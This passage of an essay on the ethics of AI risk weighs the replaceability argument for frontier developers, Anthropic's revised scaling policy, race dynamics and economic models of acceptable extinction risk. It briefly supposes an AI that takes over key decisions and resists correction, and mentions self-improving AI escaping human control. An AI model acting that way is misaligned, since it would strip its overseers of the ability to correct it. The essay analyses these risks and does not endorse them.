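Now suppose the hospital monitors its results closely enough to detect the bad system within a month and switch it off. Installing now then risks a net loss of only three lives, and the trial is worth the delay only if *q* is above one third. A duty to monitor and stop therefore lets people have the benefits sooner, because the hospital can start with less certainty.

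Several of the other duties take little time. Testing a filter through a contractor's account might take an afternoon, and asking more than 16 people what a model can do might take a week. OpenAI's September pause lasted about a week. Someone who objects to precautions in general has to explain which benefits these particular precautions would have prevented.

Monitoring can replace waiting only if the harm can still be stopped once it is detected. A hospital can switch off its software after three deaths and return to the old way of sorting patients. But if a model has given someone a workable recipe for a biological weapon, that person still has the recipe even if the model's output is halted in 35 seconds.

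## May a developer take a risk because others would take it anyway?

Testing a model for longer, or keeping it off the market, protects people only if nobody else releases something just as dangerous in the meantime. A developer that can't show that its model is safe enough may therefore reply that holding it back would achieve nothing, since a less careful rival will have a similar one within months. Arms dealers have long defended their trade in the same way. For a company building advanced AI, this replaceability argument runs:

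1. Other developers will build dangerous AI whether or not this one does.
2. If a careful developer joins them at the frontier, the total risk will be lower than if it stays out, even counting the risk from its own systems.
3. A developer may impose a risk on people if doing so lowers the total risk they face.
4. So the careful developer may build dangerous AI.

Statements 1 and 2 are predictions that evidence can support or undermine, but evidence about the AI industry would not settle statement 3, because it is a moral principle.

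The argument depends on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. A model's absolute risk is all the risk it poses, while its marginal risk is only what it adds to the risk that other developers' models would pose anyway. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its model added almost no risk, although the public is in more danger than it was the week before.

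### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, used to include a promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic argues that society's safety depends on many developers, so "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It says that if one developer paused to install safeguards while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

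The same passage appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8. This version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry. For AI that could automate research, for example, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, couldn't use the models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The plan doesn't guarantee that the company will meet the recommended standard.

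In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each must contain a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the benefits justify the risks and why. If Anthropic finds that AI like its own poses a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also discuss:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
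- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what good it does by continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

Normally the chief executive and one senior officer approve the report. When marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it too.

These rules make it harder to use the argument without disclosing it. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high enough for the extra steps to apply. Relying on marginal risk doesn't trigger a compulsory outside review. Anthropic must commission one only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, though the trust can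 ask for a review in other cases.

Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This assumes that those risks are unavoidable, but Anthropic's own conduct may help determine whether they are.

An appendix to the policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors' behaviour. If it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. The replaceability argument concerns the case where rivals are close behind and careless, and in that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

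Other developers have reserved similar freedom. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society if only one company adopted them. OpenAI's clause was narrower than Anthropic's present policy because it applied only after a competitor had released such a system, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise before the situation it feared had arisen.

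### The "societal cost-benefit test"

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test". It had rated the direct risks from its models as low, so it didn't need to argue that rivals were worse. The benefits it counted were things it can do only as a leading company: direct effort towards uses such as medicine and education, inform governments about dangers that other developers might play down, and make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy. It argues that developing such practices requires a company that has to compete, because outsiders can only theorise about what is practical. Its examples include Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, and its techniques for stopping users from talking a model out of its safeguards.

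Anthropic also described how it may increase the danger. Rivals can train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, or study Claude to learn how to improve them. Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. Anthropic may therefore be speeding up companies that build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

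Anthropic doesn't think faster progress is obviously worse. It leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and less time for governments to respond. But it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and might bring very capable AI while computing hardware is still scarce and training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Anthropic called acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" and did not change its verdict.

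Anthropic's August report, which raised some of the risk ratings, reached the same conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds, "They would think that." He adds that Anthropic can't be objective about this, and that its lead also pushes competitors, particularly OpenAI, to work harder. Anthropic didn't estimate the size of this acceleration, which determines whether it should be a caveat or the main item in the calculation.

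### How a small acceleration changes the answer

Suppose two developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next twenty years. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.75%, or about 10%. A careful newcomer could build similar systems with a risk of only 3%.

If the newcomer joins in and nothing else changes, the total rises to 13, although its systems are safer than anyone else's. Being more careful than its competitors therefore isn't enough to make statement 2 true. The newcomer also has to change what they do. Suppose both competitors copy all its methods, and the risk from each falls from 5 points to 3. The total is then 9, one point lower than without the newcomer, even though the newcomer's own systems account for three. If only one competitor copies its methods, the total is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11, which is higher than the 10 points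 there would have been without the newcomer.

Now suppose both rivals do copy the methods, but the newcomer's presence also speeds them up, leaving them less time to make their systems safe.

| | Rivals' risk | Newcomer's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Joins, without speeding up rivals | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Joins, and rivals' risk rises by a tenth | 6.6 | 3 | 9.6 |
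| Joins, and rivals' risk rises by a sixth | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Joins, and rivals' risk rises by a quarter | 7.5 | 3 | 10.5 |

If the newcomer's entry raises the rivals' risk by a sixth, that is enough to cancel the newcomer's contribution. If each month of extra preparation would cut the rivals' remaining risk by 3%, this would happen if the newcomer led them to release their systems a little over five months earlier. These figures are invented, and if Anthropic is right that faster progress might reduce risk, speeding up the rivals could add to the newcomer's benefit instead. But the benefit is a small difference between large numbers, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the newcomer had stayed out, so a company could easily be wrong in good faith about whether its entry raises or lowers risk.

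The example concerns a decision to enter the race, but a company that has already entered must decide whether to stay in it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its published methods would still be available, many of its researchers would probably go to competitors, and the acceleration it has already caused would remain. Founding the company could have been a mistake even if closing it now would also be a mistake.

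Showing that a company does good overall also doesn't settle whether it should train its next model. The triage software saves four lives a year, but that doesn't excuse the hospital for refusing a cheap alarm. Similarly, if Anthropic could delay training its next model by six months and keep nearly all its influence, the good it does by existing wouldn't justify training that model now.

### George's job and the tidy burglar

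Bernard Williams tested this kind of reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) with the case of George, a chemist. George is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

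If only consequences matter, George should take the job, because his family will have an income and the weapons will arrive later. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. He held that people are especially responsible for what they do themselves, rather than for what others do. He also held that George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, so demanding that he set it aside whenever someone else's plans make that useful attacks his integrity.

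Williams makes a good case that George may refuse, but it is less clear that he must. Someone living where an army might use the weapons would surely want him to accept. Integrity also gives Anthropic's founders less reason to refuse than it gives George, because they don't oppose building AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, entered the field hoping it would speed up medical progress.

George resembles an individual AI researcher more than he does a company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Somebody else can fill a researcher's post, so each could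 reasonably ask who would have it otherwise.

A company's position differs from George's in two ways that weaken its argument. First, George keeps the zealous man out by taking the laboratory's only vacancy, whereas OpenAI stayed in business when Anthropic's founders left to start a new company. (A driverless taxi, by contrast, does replace a human driver on the trip it makes.) Second, George does good by working slowly, which a company that has to stay at the frontier can't do. If George could keep his job only by producing new weapons as fast as the zealous man would have, he would have much less reason to take it.

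The principle that people may impose a risk whenever this lowers the total risk also faces a difficulty. Suppose a gang is about to empty a house and smash its windows. Another burglar gets there first, takes the same things and leaves the windows intact. The owner is better off than she would have been, but she still has a complaint against him, because she is entitled not to be robbed by anyone. He does not answer that complaint by pointing out that the gang would have done worse.

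A driverless car company can fairly ask for credit for reducing the danger from human drivers, because societies have lawfully accepted that danger. But if an AI developer's rivals are wrong to build dangerous AI, their wrongdoing can't set the standard for everyone else. A defender of the careful developer can reply that the burglar isn't trying to help the owner, and that someone who took her paintings to keep them from the gang, then returned them, would deserve her thanks. The structure of this reply seems right to me, but accepting it has a drawback.

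It makes the defence depend on what the developer does with its gains and whether it tries to stop the gang as well as reach the house first.

### When every developer makes the argument

Jonathan Glover examined a related excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The bandits feel uneasy about this, so the next week each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers again have nothing to eat, but now each bandit can say that nobody could notice the difference he made. Glover holds each bandit responsible for his share of the harm, which is still one lunch because he still took a hundred beans.

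The same reply applies to a developer that defends taking part in the race by saying it speeds up progress too little to matter. The reply is weaker if the developer's presence lowers the total harm, because then there is no added harm to divide. Even then, the developers together may be doing something indefensible.

Suppose again that three companies are racing and that the total risk is 9 points. It would be 10 if the newcomer withdrew and 2 if all three agreed to slow down. The newcomer is right that leaving on its own would make things worse, but the three companies are still exposing everyone to 7 points of risk that they could remove by agreement. Since an agreement would reduce risk seven times as much as the newcomer's presence does, the newcomer should care a great deal about how it affects the chances of one. If its conduct makes an agreement 15 percentage points less likely, expected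 risk rises by 0.15 × 7 ≈ 1 point, which cancels the reduction from its presence.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar demand without the numbers. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he says he is not sure whether being able to build a technology more safely than others makes it moral to build one that threatens everyone's life. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "*change the circumstances*". Anthropic's policy is less demanding, since it only requires the company to describe what it has done to encourage regulation and inform the public.

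Contractualists have a further reason to worry because they test general principles, and the principle here would allow anyone who sincerely expects to be more careful than the competition to join the race. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they distrusted Google with the technology. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative. The older companies stayed in the race as each new one joined.

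Anthropic's February report contains a test that partly addresses this worry. The report defines absolute risk as the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company can recommend its conduct to everyone if it passes this test. If it fails and appeals to marginal risk instead, it is relying on a permission it wouldn't want its rivals to use.

### Would the rivals be worse?

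The prediction that others will build dangerous AI anyway is well supported for the short run, because several well-funded companies in the United States and China are already building it. It is much less certain whether they would take the same risks at the same speed if one of the leaders slowed down.

The evidence that other developers are less careful is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. But if Anthropic withdrew, OpenAI and Google would be the most likely to lead the field, and the index ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment. The institute isn't a neutral judge of Anthropic, since its chair, Max Tegmark, has publicly called the company unsafe. Still, a comparison with the worst developers doesn't show that Anthropic is much safer than those likely to replace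 it. Anthropic also failed for eleven months to run its biological filters on contractor platforms, which weakens that case.

Anthropic also has a motive to judge its rivals harshly. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked there from October 2024 to late summer 2026 and led a research infrastructure team, describes this motive in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Much of the company's case for pushing the frontier rests on distrust of other developers, so the better it thinks of them, the harder it is to justify its own speed. Zarkesh adds that staff who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, and admits to recognising this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

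Soares gives a small example from September, when an interviewer asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill everyone. Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon hadn't mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon had said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

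A motive to believe the comparison is a good reason for someone else to check it. The motive doesn't make the comparison false, and former employees have motives too. Anthropic's board and trust are better placed to check it than its chief executive, and outside evaluators who have worked with several developers would be better placed still.

### Does a leader pull the others up?

The other empirical claim is that a careful developer makes its rivals more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Competitors can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its practices if good researchers prefer to work for a responsible company. Amodei tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost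 always become much more interested in the practice. He therefore thinks Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed, but lists among the points in its favour that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Looser practices also spread. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

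Amodei admits to a "real tension" here, because a leading company can pull others up more strongly but also accelerates the field. He adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so a company might do nearly as much good from slightly further back. In the earlier example, suppose that the newcomer stays just behind the leaders and persuades each rival to cut its risk only to 3.2 points, but doesn't speed them up. The total is then 3.2 + 3.2 + 3 = 9.4. If leading brings each rival down to 3 points but then raises the risk from both by a quarter, the total is 3.75 + 3.75 + 3 = 10.5. Zarkesh says that Anthropic's strategy was once to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and that the company later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

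The lead may also be too short for the policy to work as intended. Anthropic promises to use a clear lead to make its most capable models safe, but only while the lead lasts. CA23 expects it to last less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have accelerated its competitors in exchange for a few weeks of extra safety research at the end.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It alleges that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has quietly weakened its safety pledges. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tegmark and Soares. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement, calls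 the attempt to build such AI "reckless" in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) gives the center's more specific charges: Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Constantin also notes that the signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. They can't all think Anthropic should slow down, so the length of the list is little evidence of whether Anthropic's existence raises or lowers the total risk.

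The statement only partly addresses the replaceability argument. The argument requires Anthropic to leave the world safer than it would otherwise be, not to be safe in absolute terms. If both of the argument's predictions are true, someone can warn about a technology and build it without contradiction. The charge about branding is harder to answer. A customer or investor who hears "we are the safe company" hasn't heard the case Anthropic relies on, which is "we are dangerous, but the world would be more dangerous without us".

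Amodei's essay contains Anthropic's fullest defence of its strategy. He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and its benefits would be great. He believes safe AI is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Zarkesh no longer thinks Anthropic's net effect is clearly good, but credits it with publishing valuable research, admitting outside evaluators and making costly decisions recently.

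The record on the charge about legislation is mixed. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and Amodei's essay proposes a national law that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that an earlier draft bill from the company, leaked in October, was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. His overall view of the company is that one can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

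### A six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had argued in February that a developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe, so the delay tests how far that argument applies. Evidently Anthropic doesn't think it will lose its influence by waiting six weeks.

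The delay may matter most for its influence on other companies. Anthropic's argument assumes that competitors will keep racing whatever it does, yet will copy its safety practices. They might well do both when the practices are easy to adopt. Slowing down is a much greater sacrifice, and evidence on whether competitors would copy it is only beginning to arrive. Zarkesh points to OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are among the industry's most closely guarded figures. OpenAI did so without any assurance that competitors would follow. Zarkesh reads this as a step towards a shared way of pacing development, but allows that OpenAI may expect this measure to favour it.

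If OpenAI and Google slow down too, Anthropic will have less reason to say that others would take the risk anyway. If they don't, that will support the claim less than it seems to, because a company that won't match a rival's voluntary six-week delay may still accept a longer one that binds everyone.

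## Can very large benefits justify a risk of catastrophe for everyone?

Suppose a developer had no rivals and could decide alone whether to launch a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The AI might cure most diseases and make everyone rich, or it might kill everyone. As with the hospital's patients, the people at risk would be the same people who stood to gain. But the hospital can switch its software off after a few deaths, whereas the developer might have no chance to stop the AI before it killed everyone.

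Nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) collects estimates from zero to almost 100%, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI put the probability at roughly 10–25%. Since there are no past cases to base an estimate on, it is more useful to ask how high the risk could be before the benefits stopped justifying it.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

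In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones starts with a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year it runs, the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10%, about five times as fast as American living standards have grown, and has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

To compare the two, Jones puts a dollar value on life. Typical estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing a year of life is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year adds 10%, so it is worth doing. If the chance of extinction were 2% a year, the loss would be equivalent to 12%, and the society should never start running the AI.

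As people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them, and life becomes more valuable compared with money. The society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists express with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. With death at 0 and today's average consumption at 1, Jones's formula for γ = 2 becomes

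well-being = 7 − 1/consumption,

which gives 6 today, 6.5 for someone twice as rich and never more than 7.

With γ at 1, the society should run the AI for 40 years. It would be 55 times richer if it survived, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and the total risk of extinction would be 4%.

Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, followed by permanent benefits. The alternative is a world without the AI, in which consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

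| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The row for γ = 2 shows why longer life matters so much. Unlimited wealth raises well-being only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would take people part of the way anyway. Total future well-being, by Jones's formula, which counts later years for less, is 325 without the AI and 350 with unlimited wealth. The gamble is therefore worth taking only if the risk is below 1 − 325/350, or about 7%. Also doubling the length of life raises the total to 467 and the limit to 1 − 325/467, or about 30%.

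On these figures, wealth alone doesn't justify a risk of 10–25% unless γ is close to 1. Jones finds the results for such values "unappealing", since with γ at 1 or below, unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. The case for accepting a risk as high as 10–25% therefore depends on medical benefits. If AI less powerful than a superintelligence could supply most of the cures, a developer couldn't count those cures as benefits of taking the risk.

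Growiec and Prettner add a danger that Jones leaves out. An AI whose aims are good at launch could go wrong years later as conditions change, and people might no longer be able to correct it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such an AI arrives, a 50% chance that it then takes over the main decisions, a 50% chance that its aims are bad from the start and, if they aren't, a 50% chance that it goes wrong later and resists correction. The chance of disaster is

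0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 19%,

and a third of that comes from an AI that even a perfect test at launch would have approved. They conclude that if the risk can't be brought down to zero, a planner with a realistic dislike of risk may prefer not to build the AI at all. Only if well-being has no ceiling does this result reverse.

### Bostrom's break-even rule

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his argument mainly on longer life and considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which people who warn about superintelligence often use. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes radically.

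Suppose that people have L0 years left on average without the technology and L1 years if it works, and that with probability *p* it kills everyone at once. If they go ahead, they can expect (1 − *p*) × L1 years. This is more than L0 when

*p* < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40, which is roughly the world's life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. For L1, he supposes that rejuvenation treatments would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). The gamble increases life expectancy if the risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60) if the technology added only twenty years, and 2.4% if it added only one.

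An obvious objection is that nobody should treat the thirteenth century of life as equal to the next ten years, but this doesn't lower the limit very far. Bostrom says few people would stake their lives on a coin flip for the chance to double the time they have left, although under the rule that is an even bet. Even so, someone who cared nothing about any year after the next hundred would still have a limit of 1 − 40/100, or 60%.

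The figure of 1,400 years is more doubtful. Suppose that a launch that kills no one has only a one-in-ten chance of achieving it and otherwise changes nothing. L1 is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit is still 77%. But 140 of those 176 years come from a treatment that doesn't exist, so the rule can make an enormous risk look attractive based on a guess.

### Launching later

Both the 97% figure and Jones's limits come from comparing going ahead with *never* going ahead, not with waiting until the risk is lower. A patient who would choose a dangerous operation over no operation might still wait for a better surgeon.

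Suppose that a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Launching now gives people 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 expected years, far more than 40, so the launch passes the break-even test easily. If everyone waits ten years instead, the risk falls to 17%. On Bostrom's assumptions, each person has a 78% chance of living until the launch and can expect about nine years of life in the meantime:

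9 + 0.78 × 0.83 × 1,400 ≈ 910 years.

A risk that was "worth taking" would thus cost people about 200 expected years each, compared with waiting. Bostrom works out the best delay for a range of assumptions:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
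| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from the launch by more than the chance that a person dies that year and misses a launch they would have survived. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die in that year, and each would have had a four-in-five chance of surviving an immediate launch, so the loss is also about two points. Because the gain and the loss are nearly equal, people should wait only a few months.

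The delays become longer if people care less about the distant future. If they discount later years by 3% a year, the best choice when facing a 50% risk that nobody can reduce changes from launching now to never launching.

Bostrom also thinks safety research will go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a pause that came too early could discredit later ones, and that a ban that exempted national security could push the work into the military.

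In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom has a point, since in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best launch date is earlier than the default date. But Bostrom wants a pause at the most dangerous moment, and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

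The timing argument depends on two numbers nobody can measure, the present risk and how fast research reduces it. In one version of the model, developers learn about the risk by testing. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes each test 80% of the time, so several passes in a row are weak evidence that it is safe. A developer who is eager to launch also has a motive to believe that waiting would achieve little.

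### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom leaves them out, and he says in introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that working out the best timing all things considered would require looking at factors he doesn't cover.

The break-even rule can include them. Suppose that if humanity survives, another ten trillion people will each live for 80 years, which is about what we would get from ten billion births a century for 100,000 years. Divided among the eight billion people alive today, that is F = 100,000 future years for each of us. For simplicity, assume the future has the same value with or without the AI. Going ahead is then better than never doing so if (1 − *p*) × (L1 + F) is greater than L0 + F, or

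*p* < (L1 − L0)/(L1 + F) = 1,360/101,400 ≈ 1.3%.

Counting future people lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97% to about 1%. It also justifies waiting for much smaller reductions in risk. A year's delay gives each living person a 2.5% chance of missing 1,360 extra years, an expected loss of 34 years. If only living people count, each percentage point of risk removed is worth 14 years, so the delay must remove about 2.4 points to be worthwhile. If future people count too, each point is worth 1,014 years, and the delay needs to remove only about a thirtieth of a point.

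Jones found that giving the future more weight can have the opposite effect. With γ at 2 and unlimited wealth, it lowers the limit from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double. The limit rises because future generations would live longer too. In Jones's simplest example, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the total value of the future, so it is worth a 50% risk of losing that future.

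But this again compares launching now with never launching. A society that waited twenty years and then launched at a 1% risk would get nearly the whole benefit, since only those who died in the meantime would miss it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends his model to examine whether to pause. After Houlden fixed an error in the code in August 2025, the extended model showed that some pause is best on certain assumptions.

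Some philosophers would object to counting future people, because a person who is never conceived isn't deprived of anything and can't complain. On that view, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but it is no worse than eight billion separate deaths. Jones's model similarly treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people instinctively see these as different, and that this instinct would justify lower limits. The instinct seems sound, because if 800 million people died, the survivors could rebuild, have children and carry on what the dead had cared about.

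People who decide with their own survival in mind will therefore accept too much risk if future people count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should be willing to take larger risks. Binder adds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, since someone who can build a safer system may launch it sooner.

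### Jonas's prohibition

Hans Jonas argues in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that we should reject such a gamble without weighing its probability against the benefits. The book, first published in German in 1979, was about technology in general and appeared when people feared nuclear war and ecological collapse. Its principle, as quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, is that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". The word "essence" extends the principle beyond extinction. A future in which people survived in comfort but had lost their dignity would also violate it, and Jonas thought it would be even worse if they had changed so much that they didn't object.

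Jonas had two main reasons. The first was that our power to change the world has grown faster than our ability to predict the results, so we should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. He called this a "heuristics of fear", meaning that we should deliberately imagine the harm to future generations and let it move us. The second was that responsibility for the future resembles a parent's responsibility for a child, which doesn't depend on anything the child has agreed to or can offer in return.

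The comparison with a parent makes the principle hard to dismiss. Parents may not risk a healthy child's life for a fortune, even if the odds are excellent and the child would share the money, but they may agree to a dangerous operation for a dying child. Bostrom and Jonas in effect disagree about which of these children humanity resembles. Every person alive is dying, as Bostrom says, but humanity isn't, because it continues as its members die and others are born. Bostrom's remark that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence is a weaker reply to Jonas than it first seems, because Jonas never claimed that caution would let people live forever.

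A better reply is that humanity may be in danger without AI too. Suppose that wars, pandemics and other disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that a superintelligence would carry a 2% risk at launch but then cut the yearly risk to 0.01%. The chance that humanity survives the next century is

- without the AI: e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%
- with the AI: 0.98 × e^(−0.01) ≈ 97%

If these figures were right, both choices would risk humanity's existence, and a rule against ever doing so would forbid both. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would want the AI, but would not launch it today if research could cut the launch risk by a tenth each year. Waiting the first year would lower the launch risk by 0.2 percentage points and add only about 0.09 points of risk from other disasters. They would wait about eight years, until the launch risk was below 1%.

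Read as an absolute ban, Jonas's principle is too strict, because almost any new technology has some tiny chance of contributing to the end of humanity. It is more plausible as a rule that we may accept a danger to humanity to reduce a greater one, but not to make life more comfortable. Jones's results come close to this. If the future isn't discounted and the AI doesn't lengthen life, his limit on acceptable risk falls to zero, even if the AI would bring unlimited wealth.

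*On the Outcry of Mute Things* argues that Jonas's attempt to prove that humanity ought to exist fails as it stands, though it can be partly repaired. One can accept Jonas's principle without the proof, since most people who think extinction would be a catastrophe didn't reach that view through metaphysics. Others have worried about who would enforce the principle. *Hans Jonas's Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* (Dinneen 2014) defends Jonas against the charge of favouring an ecological dictatorship. The worry applies to AI as well, because a worldwide ban might require a powerful surveillance system, and Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarian government among the ways a pause could go wrong. Losing political freedom permanently could itself be the sort of damage to humanity's "essence" that Jonas wanted to prevent.

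### Accepting a risk on everyone's behalf

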